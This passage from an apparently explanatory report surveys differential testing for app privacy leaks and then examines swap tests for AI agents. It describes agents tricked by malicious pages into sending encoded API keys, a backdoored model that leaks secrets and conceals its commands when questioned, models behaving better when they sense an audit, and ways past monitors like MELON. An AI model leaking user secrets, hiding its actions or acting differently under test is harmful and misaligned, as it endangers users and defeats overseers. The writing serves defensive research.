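The researchers chose K by testing 200 apps without changing any private data, so that every remaining difference was noise. With K = 1, 55 apps had unexplained differences after an average of 4.6 runs. With K = 3, 39 apps did, after an average of 7.8 runs. Raising K to 5 increased the average to 10.9 runs without reducing the number of apps, so they chose K = 3. An average analysis took 98 minutes. One phone would therefore need about 186 years to check a million apps, though the work is easy to divide among many phones.

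### A difference of nine bits

Continella and colleagues give a small example. Suppose that the baseline contains two requests to the same address, along with one to another site that plays no part in what follows:

- `domain.com/path?key=111111111_4716ac99767e`
- `domain.com/path?key=111111111_6fa092d4891a`

After the change to the private data, the app sends:

- `domain.com/path?key=999999999_4716ac99767e`

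Agrigento looks up the domain, the path and the label `key` in the tree, and finds two known values there but not the new one. It lines up the new value with the first, which is the more similar of the two, using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm. The algorithm inserts gaps so that matching characters end up in the same positions. Everything from the underscore onwards matches, so Agrigento replaces the rest with a wildcard, which gives the pattern `*_4716ac99767e`. It then reports the part of the new value that the wildcard covers, `999999999`, as the difference.

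The app's score S is the sum of the scores of all its differences:

S = Σ min distance(d, f)

where the sum runs over the differences d, and the minimum is over the values f that the baseline holds in the same position. If the two values have the same length, the distance is the number of bits in which they differ. If they have different lengths, it is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other, multiplied by eight because a character occupies eight bits.

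Computers store the characters "1" and "9" as 00110001 and 00111001, which differ in one bit, so nine such characters give a score of 9 bits. If the app had sent eight "9"s instead of nine, the lengths would have differed, and the score would have been nine edits times eight bits, or 72 bits.

The score is therefore a poor measure of how much information has leaked. An unknown nine-digit number has a billion possible values and contains about 30 bits, whatever its digits are. Continella and colleagues describe the score as a useful estimate and use it only to rank alerts, but they suggest that a later version could discard alerts with low scores. That would be risky, because a cutoff of 10 bits would discard the leak in their own example. They also present the score as a way to limit how much an attacker can send without raising an alarm, but it can't guarantee such a limit if a 30-bit number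 can score only 9 bits.

### What Agrigento found

The largest comparison used 750 apps that had also been used to test ReCon. AppAudit, one of the other tools, scans the code for possible leaks and then partly simulates the app to check them.

| Tool | Method | Apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid | Static taint tracking | 44 |
| AppAudit | Static tracking with simulated runs | 46 |
| TaintDroid (as part of a system called Andrubis) | Dynamic taint tracking | 72 |
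| ReCon | Learning from request structure | 155 |
| Agrigento | Differential analysis | 278 |

These are counts of flagged apps, and nobody checked all of them by hand. They also overstate Agrigento's lead, because the tools analysed the apps on different occasions, and a tool can only detect a leak if the app sends the data during the test. ReCon's developers therefore reran their system on the traffic that Agrigento had recorded. It flagged 229 apps, all of which Agrigento had also flagged. So differences in the traffic accounted for about 60% of the original gap.

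That left 49 apps that only Agrigento had flagged. The researchers reverse-engineered these apps and confirmed leaks in 32. They counted 5 as false alarms and could not decide about the other 12 because the code was too complex. In the original comparison, ReCon had flagged 42 apps that Agrigento had not. Of these, 23 sent no traffic during Agrigento's test. The researchers searched the traffic of the other 19 for the private values and their common encodings, and found nothing. This is only limited evidence that these 19 apps leaked nothing, since such a search would also have missed InMobi's leak.

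The researchers then tested the 100 most popular apps on Google Play in July 2016, changing all eight kinds of private data at once. Agrigento flagged 46 apps, and manual analysis confirmed 42. Of these, 31 sent some private data in plain text and the other 11 sent it only in disguise. Eleven apps, some of which also leaked in plainer ways, used disguises that hid the value even after Agrigento replaced encrypted text with the original it had recorded. One of these disguises came from a library made by the analytics company ThreatMetrix, which collected the phone's serial number, location and network address and XORed them with a random key.

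### The price of flagging every unexplained change

A text search raises an alarm only when it finds a match, so it misses data in an unfamiliar encoding. Agrigento instead uses matches to identify harmless values. It clears any value that matches a recorded timestamp or random identifier and reports the rest, so it flags unfamiliar encodings, and an app cannot escape detection by adding random noise of its own. Continella and colleagues call this approach fail-safe because a failure to explain a value should produce a false alarm rather than a missed leak.

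The cost becomes clear when the question is which data leaked. For this, the researchers changed one kind of data at a time.

| Data changed | Apps with confirmed leaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 42 | 4 |
| Android ID | 38 | 5 |
| Phone's serial number (IMEI) | 22 | 9 |
| Network hardware address (MAC) | 11 | 11 |
| SIM subscriber number (IMSI) | 6 | 13 |
| Location | 1 | 11 |
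| SIM card's serial number (ICCID) | 0 | 13 |
| Contacts | 0 | 13 |
| Phone number | 0 | 16 |

Suppose an app leaks the Android ID and also contains a random value that Agrigento cannot explain. When the researchers change everything at once, an alarm is correct because the app does leak the Android ID. When they change only the phone number, the random value still varies and raises a false alarm. All 16 of Agrigento's alarms about phone numbers were false.

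The same effect probably makes the main result look better than it should. In the test to choose K, with no private data changed, 28 of the 100 popular apps had differences that Agrigento could not explain. If the main test used the same 100 apps, as seems likely, at least 24 of those 28 must have been real leakers, since there were only four false alarms. Agrigento would have raised an alarm for those apps whether or not the private value reached the server. The alarms were correct, but the evidence for the leaks came from the researchers who took the apps apart, not from Agrigento's comparison. Continella and colleagues note that unexplained variation was itself a strong sign of a leak, because it was rare in apps that leaked nothing. This was true of Android apps in 2016 but may not be true of other software.

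Agrigento's alarms were also more reliable because leaks were common among the apps it tested. It raised four false alarms among the 58 apps that did not leak, a false-positive rate of about 7%, yet 91% of its alarms were true. If only one app in 1,000 had leaked, about one alarm in 70 would have been true. A 7% rate is tolerable for an app store that checks each app once before release, but far too high for a monitor that checks every request.

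Continella and colleagues admit several ways in which Agrigento can miss a leak:

- An app may not leak during the test, either because it detects the analysis or because the leaking part never runs. Monkey cannot log in to an account, for example.
- Agrigento examines only two common types of web request, and it cannot open encrypted traffic if an app checks certificates with its own code.
- An app could encode data in the number of times it makes a particular request. The researchers consider this very inefficient for an attacker.
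- Agrigento ignores differences caused by some Google libraries, whose variation it could not remove. This is an exception to the fail-safe rule.

An app could also get data past Agrigento by choosing among values that a server sent it. Agrigento ignores such values because the researchers assume that they cannot be leaks, since the server does not know the private data in advance. But a server could send the app a list of 1,024 tokens, and the app could return the one whose position in the list matches ten bits of the Android ID. Seven such requests would be enough to send all 64 bits of the ID. The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT used much the same method with its prepared addresses.

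### Does the app need to send it?

Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag many apps that are working properly. A weather app, for example, has to send the user's location to give a local forecast. In *LeakDoctor*, Wang, Continella and colleagues (2019) call any transfer of private data over the network a disclosure, and call it a leak only if it serves no function of the app.

LeakDoctor's test for whether a disclosure is justifiable assumes that the user can perceive any function the disclosure serves. If a disclosure never affects the phone's screen, sound, vibration or lights, the app could have sent made-up data without the user noticing. LeakDoctor first uses Agrigento's method to find requests that depend on private data. It then checks whether the server's reply also changes when the private data does, ignoring parts of the reply that change every time. If the reply does change,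 LeakDoctor applies static taint tracking to the app's code to find out whether the reply can reach any of 255 Android functions that control those outputs. It counts a disclosure as justifiable only if the reply changes and can reach one of these functions.

Each check catches cases the other misses. An eye-test app sent the phone's serial number, SIM subscriber number and phone number in one encrypted request, and displayed the reply on the screen. The reply depended only on the serial number, so the app had no need to send the other two. GoldDream, a piece of malware, sent several identifiers and received a user number that depended on them, but it stored that number for later use and never showed it to the user.

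Wang and colleagues tested 1,060 apps and found 2,095 disclosures in 377 of them. LeakDoctor classified 1,507 of the disclosures (71.9%) as justifiable and 588 as leaks. The researchers checked the results by hand, confirmed 561 of the 588 leaks and found none among the disclosures classified as justifiable. An analyst would therefore have had 72% fewer cases to examine, though LeakDoctor added about four minutes of computing per app.

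Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.7%, which measures how well the software applies their definition of a justifiable disclosure. Other people may not share that definition. Targeted advertising counts as justifiable because the ads appear on the screen. Half of the 20 disclosures by InMobi's library were classed as justifiable. A backup service fails to meet the definition because it uploads the user's files and gets only a short confirmation in return. Wang and colleagues say that justifiable does not mean legitimate, and that analysts can set the software to treat all advertising disclosures as leaks.

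A dishonest developer could also cheat by having the server vary its reply with the private data and having the app use that reply to change something tiny on the screen. LeakDoctor would then call the disclosure justifiable, though Wang and colleagues saw no app do this. The test works best on developers who collect more than they need and have not tried to pass it. It also takes the app's functions as given, whereas an AI agent gets a new task from each user, so what it needs to send changes with each request.

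### Apps with their own encryption

Researchers found that disguised transfers were common once they had tools to detect them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022) presents ThirdEye, which looks for data that an app has encrypted itself, either on top of or instead of standard web encryption. Like Agrigento, ThirdEye intercepts an app's calls as it runs. Unlike Agrigento, it also uses rules to recognise encryption functions that developers wrote themselves. It records the inputs to these functions, so it can search the unencrypted data for private values without a second run on different data. An app could still hide a leak by using an encryption function that the rules do not cover.

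Of 12,598 apps, 2,887 (23%) used custom encryption for network traffic or files in shared storage. Of these, 2,383 sent information that companies commonly use to track people, such as the advertising ID or the list of installed apps. In 1,719 apps, at least one such item left the phone only under custom encryption. A detector that decrypted only the standard encryption and searched the contents would have missed that item. These figures can't show whether the practice had grown since 2016, because the tools and the apps selected were different.

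In 2025, researchers from Princeton and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, measured custom encryption for a different reason, to learn whether it protects users. Citizen Lab's *WireWatch* (2025) gives their main finding, that many popular Chinese apps use their own broken encryption instead of TLS, the standard for web traffic. Uren's *Chinese Mobile App Encryption Is Suspiciously Awful* (2025) reports that they tested 1,699 leading apps from Google Play and Xiaomi's Mi Store with their own software, which automatically identifies non-standard encryption. Among Mi Store apps, 47.6% sent data protected only by proprietary encryption, compared with 3.5% on Google Play, according to *Protecting the network data of one billion people* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the hacker conference 39C3.

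WireWatch's 3.5% is consistent with ThirdEye's 23% because WireWatch counted only apps whose own encryption was the sole protection, while ThirdEye also counted apps that used their own encryption underneath standard encryption. WireWatch also did not test whether the encrypted data was private, so it counted an app that encrypts a harmless request in its own way the same as one that hides an identifier.

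The researchers analysed the nine most widely used families of protocols by hand, and found flaws in eight that let an eavesdropper decrypt the data. CyberInsider lists typical mistakes such as outdated algorithms and keys that were fixed or easy to guess. As with InMobi, much of the code came from outside libraries that developers had built into their apps. One library, from the company Shumei, had a flaw that let an attacker on the network read parts of files on the phone just from the size of the responses. Tencent and several other companies began issuing fixes, but Alibaba and Shumei did not reply by the deadline in April 2025.

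Custom encryption on this scale is a problem for Agrigento's fail-safe rule. Agrigento can replace encrypted text with the original only if the app calls Android's standard encryption functions. If an app uses its own encryption routine and its own source of randomness, its requests change in every run, and Agrigento has to flag it. In a store where nearly half of the leading apps have proprietary protocols, such alarms could become too common to be useful. Somebody then has to work out each protocol by hand, which the 39C3 abstract describes as infeasible for the hundreds that remain. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had to work out WeChat's proprietary protocol, MMTLS, before they could study tracking in its Mini Programs, because WeChat sends their analytics data through it. Mini Programs are small apps that run inside the Chinese messaging service and have almost a billion monthly users.

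Sometimes encryption is so poor that researchers can learn how it works by comparing encrypted messages. NowSecure's *What the Transsion Telemetry Research Means for Mobile Security* (2026) examines the usage data sent by phones from the Chinese company Transsion. Each encrypted message came with an index number identifying its key. Messages about the same event with the same index began with identical characters, even across phones with different software versions. Good encryption prevents this by mixing a fresh random value into every message. The pattern showed that all the phones shared one table of 64 keys. To get the table, the researcher added a small monitoring tool to Transsion's weather app and read the keys from memory on an ordinary phone. Anyone with the table can decrypt messages from every phone that uses it.

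This shortcut would not have worked on InMobi's library, even though the library was ten years older. It contained only a public key, so an analyst who copied every key in the app still could not have decrypted the requests. The analyst had to record the data before the app encrypted it, or change the Android ID and see what happened.

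## Can the same before-and-after comparison expose a leaking agent?

In principle it can. The assistant in the first section summarises a web page while it holds an API key for some other task, so nothing it sends should depend on that key. A tester can change the key, run the task again and check whether anything the assistant sends changes with it:

1. Run the task once and record every page and tool reply the agent receives.
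2. Make up two keys of the same format and length, such as KEY-12345 and KEY-80962.
3. Run the task several times with each key, in a sandbox that answers the agent's tool calls from the recording and lets nothing out.
4. Log everything the agent tries to send, including destinations, addresses, arguments and files, and the order and timing of its requests.
5. Look for anything that appears with one key and not with the other.

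If the page tricks the agent into sending the key in Base64, the log will contain `data=S0VZLTEyMzQ1` in runs with the first key and `data=S0VZLTgwOTYy` in runs with the second, so the tester can see the difference without recognising the encoding.

The recording also fixes a weakness in the phone version of the test. Continella and colleagues had to ignore values that a server had sent earlier, so an app could leak data by choosing which of those values to send back. In a replay the server's values never change, so any choice among them that depends on the key will show up as a difference. So will an agent's choice of which pages to fetch from an approved site, if it uses that choice to encode the key.

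### What else changes between two runs

The comparison is easy to interpret only if the key is the only difference between runs. Agents vary from run to run for more reasons than phone apps do, and a tester can control only some of those reasons.

| Source of variation | What the tester can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, the random choice of each word | Reuse the same random numbers, or always take the most probable word | A different key can still tip a close choice |
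| Rounding differences in the hardware | Use the same machine and software, and run one request at a time | Small differences in rented models, where the provider controls the load |
| Changing pages and tool replies | Replay recorded ones | Calls that the recording does not contain |
| Branching plans | Repeat the run, or restart from the same saved step | Rare branches |
| Randomness in code the agent runs | Fix the clock and the random numbers | Randomness from the timing of parallel processes |

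A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Given the same seed and input, the software should pick the same tokens.

Even a harmless response often comes out slightly differently when it is recomputed with the same seed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, explain that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. That order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. A rounding difference changes the chosen token only when two candidates are nearly tied, but a long answer contains many near-ties. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection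 of LLM weight exfiltration*, recomputed harmless responses from four open models with the original seeds. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one such token.

This is worse for agents, because each step builds on the last. If 41% of steps contained a changed token, only about one in 200 ten-step runs would have none. The true share is probably higher, since tool calls are shorter than chat answers, and many changed tokens don't affect what the agent does. Still, a tester can't count on two identical runs, even with the same key.

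Replaying tool replies is easier. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), a benchmark for agents that reveal sensitive conclusions, already gives its models stored replies instead of live tools. But if an agent makes a call that nobody recorded, the sandbox has to return an error or invent a reply, and the agent may then do something it would never have done in real use.

A tester can handle branching plans by comparing single steps instead of whole runs. *CascadeLedger* (2026) does this for cascades, systems that pass a question through a series of models and checkers and pay for some of the calls. Its audit restarts the system from a saved point with the same question, budget, earlier results and random seed. It then changes one piece of information that the system should not yet have access to, such as the answer from a model it has not paid for. If the system's next actions differ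 before it is allowed to see that information, the audit counts a violation.

### The key affects everything the model writes

That rule would be too strict for an agent with a key in its context. Changing the Android ID in a phone app alters only the results of calculations that use the ID, but in a language model every word of the context affects the probabilities of every later token. A different key therefore shifts all those probabilities slightly, even if the agent isn't leaking the key.

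Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They put a four-digit PIN into the instructions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for ten random even numbers. They then calculated how probable the list would have been with each of four PINs and with no PIN. The option that made the list most probable was correct in 77.2% of 250 trials, compared with 20% for guessing. They also identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities, using about 20 lists for each PIN and discarding any list that contained the PIN or something close to it.

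An agent can give away a secret without intending to. An attacker needs a copy of the model's weights and a good idea of its instructions to exploit this, so it is a minor threat to a company that rents a closed model. Unintentional leakage is a bigger problem for the swap test, because a sensitive enough comparison will find a difference in any agent.

The differences can also be large enough for a reader to notice. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked for a story that did not hint at it. No story contained the word, but a model told to keep "violin" secret described a slender stringed instrument. A second model, shown two stories and one of the secret words, picked the right story up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When models were told to avoid anything associated with the word, most wrote about conspicuously different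 things, which was also detectable. In two model families, the effect was weak or absent in the smallest versions and strong in those with 12 billion parameters or more, so this kind of noise may get worse as agents improve.

The effect depends on the task having many acceptable answers, and both studies also found tasks where the secret barely changed the output. When asked for short jokes, models told much the same stock joke whatever the secret was. When asked for numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen3-8B gave nearly identical lists, and detection was no better than guessing.

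A tester should therefore concentrate on the parts of the log where an honest agent has little freedom, such as the sites it contacts, the tools it calls and the labels and values in its web addresses. An unfamiliar string in a web address is far stronger evidence of a leak, if it changes whenever the key does, than a changed sentence in a summary. This focus will make the test poor at finding data hidden in the wording of ordinary text.

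### Data the task needs to send

An agent that logs in to a service has to send its key there, and an agent that books a table has to give the restaurant a name. If the tester swaps such data, the requests will change, as they should. The easiest remedy is to swap only data the task doesn't need, but the tester has to work out which data that is for every task.

This restriction limits what the test can find. Suppose an attacker uses a malicious page to steal the customer's address, which the agent needs for a delivery, and not the API key. A test that swaps only the key will miss the leak. Planting several kinds of irrelevant secrets helps, but it can't detect the theft of data the agent needs for its task.

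A tester could instead write down which transfers the task permits and look for differences elsewhere. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a similar rule, called noninterference with permitted leakage. In the delivery example, the address may influence only the request to the courier. With this rule, the tester would detect a second copy sent to another site, but not extra data in the request to the courier, unless the tester also specifies what that request should contain.

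Some leaks depend on who should know what, which no comparison can determine. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, covers failures such as sharing more than necessary or misjudging the audience. It used 12 everyday tasks without an attacker, and none of the three agents handled all of them correctly and safely. A language model graded the results against a list of criteria for each task. A swap test could have shown that a customer's details influenced an email, but someone would still have had to decide whether the email should include them.

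### Encryption with a fresh key

If the agent runs a short program that encrypts the API key with a new random encryption key each time, every run sends a different random-looking string, whichever API key the tester planted. Comparing the runs therefore reveals nothing.

If the program gets its randomness from the sandbox, the tester can supply the same random numbers in every run, as Continella and colleagues did to defeat InMobi's disguise. Replaying recorded tool replies prevents the agent from fetching fresh random numbers from a website. The model could also invent the encryption key itself while writing the program. Reusing the sampling seed helps keep that key the same between runs, but not reliably, because changing the API key may also change the encryption key the model invents.

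Otherwise the tester has to flag every string that nobody can explain. This is more practical in a sandbox than on a live network, because the sandbox log also records where each string came from. If a program produced the string, the tester can read that program.

Testers can also compare against runs with no API key. An agent with nothing to steal may not make the extra request, and testers could notice its absence even if the program normally encrypts the contents. But an honest agent may also act differently when it can't find a key it expects, and a carefully built backdoor could send a dummy message of the same size. A missing request would be a good reason to investigate but poor proof on its own.

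### How many runs it takes

Because runs vary, the tester has to decide when a difference is more than chance. Suppose a new form of request turns up in 3 of 10 runs with the second API key and in none of 10 runs with the first. It might contain the key. It might also be a harmless request that the agent makes now and then. If three of the 20 runs contain the request for reasons unrelated to the key, the probability that all three fall in the second group is

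(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.11

This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing two small groups, and it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Four runs in 10 against none in 10 would give 0.043. More runs with the first key also lower the p-value, and the tester can reuse them in later comparisons. For example, three runs in 10 against none in 30 gives 0.012.

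However, an agent's log contains many kinds of request, and the tester will check them all. With 50 kinds, a threshold of 0.05 could produce two or three false alarms by chance. Dividing the threshold by 50 would correct for this, but a request would then have to appear in 8 of 10 runs on one side of the comparison and in none on the other. A more efficient method is to use the first batch of runs to pick out suspicious requests and then test only those on a fresh batch.

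Frequent leaks are easy to find this way. The attacks by Lan and colleagues succeeded in 88% of runs, so a few runs with each key would probably be enough. Rare leaks are much harder to find. If an agent leaks in 1% of runs, the tester needs about 300 runs with a given key for a 95% chance of seeing even one leak, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. One sighting is still weak evidence, because 1 in 300 against 0 in 300 has a p-value of 0.5. The tester should then return to the step just before the odd request and repeat it many times with each key, since reaching that step may have been the rare part.

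A tester with access to the model's probabilities may need far fewer runs. After a single run, they can calculate how probable the agent's request would have been with the other key in the context. An encoded copy of the first key should become extremely improbable, while ordinary text should change only slightly in probability. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this calculation for the opposite purpose. The method would not work on a string that a program had encrypted, because the model never wrote that string.

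*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) uses a similar calculation to check whether private text from one part of a system influences another part. The measured influence was 54.4% when the second part could see the text and 13.6% when a mask hid it. Planting random strings and waiting for them to reappear detected nothing in either condition. The measured influence did not fall to zero when the text was hidden, which suggests that such a test needs its own baseline.

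### Running a copy that never had the secret

*TightLip* (Yumerefendi, Mickle and Cox, 2007) applied this comparison to ordinary programs as they ran. It modified Linux so that when a program opens a sensitive file, the system creates a second copy of the running program, called a doppelganger. The original gets the real file, and the doppelganger gets a scrubbed one of the same size, in the simplest case with every character replaced by an x. The two then run side by side, and the system lets a message out if both try to send the same one. If their messages differ, the system treats this as a possible leak and can block the message, stop the program or send the doppelganger's version.

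Like Agrigento later, TightLip had to control for other differences between the two copies. When the original reads the clock or receives data from the network, the system stores the result and gives the doppelganger an identical one. The slowdown was surprisingly small, at about 5% for a web server and 30% in the worst case, a file server sending very small files.

The design relied on programs that copy data without interpreting it, as web servers and file servers do. If the scrubbed file makes the doppelganger behave differently from the original, the system can no longer compare the two and has to treat everything the original does from then on as sensitive. A language model interprets everything it reads, so an agent that opened a file full of x's might well report the problem or look for another file. A tester would therefore need realistic replacements.

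Yumerefendi and colleagues also point out that a replacement can fail to reveal a leak by chance. If a program leaks only whether a number is odd or even, and the scrubbed number happens to have the same parity as the real one, the two messages match and the test misses the leak. A swap test with two random keys would miss a one-bit leak half the time. With five keys, it would miss the leak 1 time in 16, because all five would have to share the same bit. With two keys, it would miss a ten-bit leak about 1 time in 1,000.

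*Towards Practical Avoidance of Information Leakage in Enterprise Networks* (Croft and Caesar, 2011) proposed extending the idea to a company's whole network. Each machine runs shadow copies of the programs that handle private data, and messages between machines carry both the real and the scrubbed version. When a message leaves the company and the two versions differ, only the scrubbed one goes out. The shadow copies would at most double the traffic inside the network, as long as they behave like the originals. Croft and Caesar describe a design and parts of an implementation but don't measure how many leaks it stops.

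This rule has an advantage over a detector because nobody has to decide whether a difference is a leak. The message comes from a process that never had the private data, so an attacker can't use encryption or clever wording to hide that data in it. An agent could work the same way if a copy of it with made-up data handled all outside communication. This would suit web research, where the agent doesn't need to reveal anything private. It would fail whenever the real data has to go out. For example, a customer would receive an invoice with invented figures.

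### Hiding the user's request instead

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, apply a before-and-after comparison to working agents, but they change the user's request and leave the private data alone. If a malicious page has taken over the agent, the agent's next action will depend on the page and hardly at all on what the user asked for. At each step, before the harness carries out a tool call, MELON does the following:

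1. It gives the model the tool outputs received so far, with the user's request replaced by a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
2. It stores any tool calls the model makes in response. A harmless page should produce none.
3. It compares the agent's real tool call with all the stored ones, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning.
4. If the similarity is above 0.8, it stops the agent.

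Unlike most comparisons, this one raises the alarm on a match rather than a difference. Storing the calls matters because the agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while in the masked run it goes straight to the attacker's.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. MELON reduced the average success rate of four styles of attack against GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the cost of running the model and, when there was no attack, reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 80% to 68%.

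MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks rather than errors. That is a fair point about how such tasks are designed, but MELON will still block the agent when a user asks it to follow an online to-do list.

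Zhu and colleagues also prove that errors shrink exponentially as MELON adds more masked runs with different neutral requests, provided the runs err independently. Independence seems doubtful when the same model reads the same page every time.

In about 73% of 66 attacks that got past MELON, the attacker wanted the agent to say something to the user, which MELON misses because it checks only tool calls. In others, the masked run repeated a call that the original run had no need to make, or the model invented information or a tool that did not exist.

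For emails, MELON compares only the recipients and ignores the contents, so encoding the stolen data doesn't help the attacker. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a harmless email from one containing a secret if the user asked for an email to that person. It would probably also miss the backdoored model from the second section, because the trigger is in the user's own question. Masking the question removes the trigger, so the masked run would contain no suspicious call to match.

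### Recomputing what the model wrote

Rinberg and colleagues use a comparison against a different thief, an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and wants to steal the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. The defender logs each input and output with its random seed, and a separate trusted server recomputes a random sample of the outputs. With the input and seed fixed, the model could usually have produced only one token at each position. A different token is suspicious unless the two tokens' scores were so close that rounding could have decided between them.

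Such close calls occurred at only about 2% of tokens, which leaves a thief little room to hide data. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method cut the information that could escape to below 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%. With this method in place, stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabits of daily traffic would take more than 200 times as long.

The comparison would not expose any of the leaking agents described so far. When a web page tricks a model into sending a key, the model is working correctly, so the trusted server will reproduce the same request. It will also reproduce the effects of a backdoor in the weights. Rinberg and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover a model whose intended behaviour is to leak. Their method checks the software that picks the tokens, which the swap test assumes is working correctly.

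Small secrets can also get past it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated a thief who knows the seed and changes a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied. On one model, they did not detect a thief sending 0.03 bits per token in any of 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses. That rate is far too slow for stealing weights, but a 120-bit key needs only about 4,000 tokens, or some 14 responses of the length in their test.

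Their way of adding up evidence could be useful for the swap test, though. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until it drops below 0.05 will eventually succeed, even with an honest agent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score that starts at 1. Each response multiplies the score by a factor, which is above 1 if the response is suspicious and below 1 if it is not. They set the factors so that honest traffic does not raise the score on average. They raise an alarm when the score reaches 200, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs. This assumes that later traffic resembles the harmless traffic used to set the factors.

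For a swap test, the tester could toss a coin before each run to choose the key, then have a program guess from the agent's requests which key was chosen. The score starts at 1, and each correct guess multiplies it by 1.5 and each wrong one by 0.5. If the requests contain no trace of the key, the guesses are right half the time and the score doesn't tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If the agent leaks every time, eight correct guesses in a row are enough to reach 20. The program can use anything in the requests, and the tester doesn't have to correct for how many things it looked at.

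### Has anyone tried it on agents?

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have swapped secrets in working agents and measured how many disguised leaks the comparison finds and how often it raises false alarms. The closest is *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses formal models of agents and computer-checked proofs. It compares an agent with the plan it is supposed to follow, and counts as a leak only what the plan itself would not reveal. In one example, the plan is to read a secret account number, read an email and write a summary, without sending anything. With an injected email, the agent fetches one address when the account number is s₁ and another when it is s₂. According to the paper, each such proof also serves as a concrete test, consisting of two secrets, one attacker input and the observation that distinguishes the runs.

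The plan deals neatly with data that the task needs to send, because what the agent sends is allowed to depend on the secret wherever the plan calls for it. This approach is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that plans as it goes.

Other tests of agents change something other than the secret, or look for the secret directly. AgentSecBench changes the untrusted content and keeps the permitted information fixed, which shows whether a web page can control the agent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of agents that other agents recruit into leaking, counts a leak when the complete secret appears word for word in a reply or tool call. This check is simple and needs no judge, but it would miss a secret encoded in Base64. Such studies could add a swap test with little extra work, because they already plant the secret and record the tool calls.

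### Triggers, and agents that notice the test

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor, trained to send out a secret at the start of an ordinary conversation. When questioned afterwards about what it had run, it did not disclose the commands in any trial. A swap test doesn't depend on what the model reports. It would have exposed this model on almost any task, because the model leaked even after a question as simple as "What is the capital of France?"

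Repeating a task is less useful for finding rarer triggers. The backdoored model in the second section was triggered only by particular words from one profession, so running a task without those words 300 times is no better than running it once. The tester should instead spread the runs over many different tasks, perhaps running each one once per key, and then repeat the tasks where the requests differ. Even then, the tester will probably miss a trigger that the attacker chose to be obscure, such as a certain date or an unusual phrase.

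An agent might also behave better because it recognises the test. A made-up key, a clock that always shows the same time or a website that never changes could be a clue. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that warning of an audit for leakage in the instructions lowered their detection rate from 79.2% to 44.0%. The leakage they studied was an involuntary trace in a list of numbers, whereas an agent that leaked on purpose could wait until it saw no signs of a test.

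Recordings of real work would make the test harder for the model to recognise. The tester takes a finished session, restores the context as it was before each request and replaces the real key throughout with a different one, so the model sees what it saw in real use except for the key. If the original request contained an encoded key, the replay should produce a different string in the same place. The agent has already sent the data by then, but the company can cancel the key and find out which page caused the leak.

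Running the swap test on every request before it goes out is less attractive. It would at least double the cost, and the company would have to simulate the second agent's actions to avoid duplicating emails and payments. It would also have time for only one or two comparisons per request, too few to distinguish a leak from ordinary variation. Before a release, a tester can run each of 100 tasks 20 times and read the few suspicious logs. After the release, replaying a random sample of sessions seems a better use of the same effort, provided the agent cannot predict which sessions the company will choose.

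## Can a secret be tracked as it passes through a language model?

The swap test needs many runs because it uses only the agent's inputs and outputs. Taint tracking would need only one, because it marks the secret and follows that mark to the point where data leaves the agent. But in an agent the secret passes through the model, and there is no reliable way to carry a mark from the model's input to its output. Recent systems therefore keep the marks in the harness and restrict what the agent may send based on what the model has read.

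### Marking too much or too little

TaintDroid could follow data through a phone app because a program copies and combines particular values. But a key in a language model's context slightly affects everything the model writes afterwards.

A cautious tracker marks all of the model's output as secret. This catches every copy of the key, but it also marks the summary of a public web page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the eventual result as label explosion, where every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

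A lenient tracker marks an output only if it resembles the source. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces one called NeuroTaint, which checks the log of a finished session to see whether content from a source, such as a web search, reached a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It searches first for a random code planted in the source, then for overlapping text, then for similar meaning. If nothing matches, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral.

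In 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real flow, NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the misses, the agent had reworded the text repeatedly or retrieved it from memory later. The tests did not cover steganography. An encrypted key shares no wording or meaning with the original, so probably only the final question, which relies on a model's guess, could catch it.

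### How FIDES labels data

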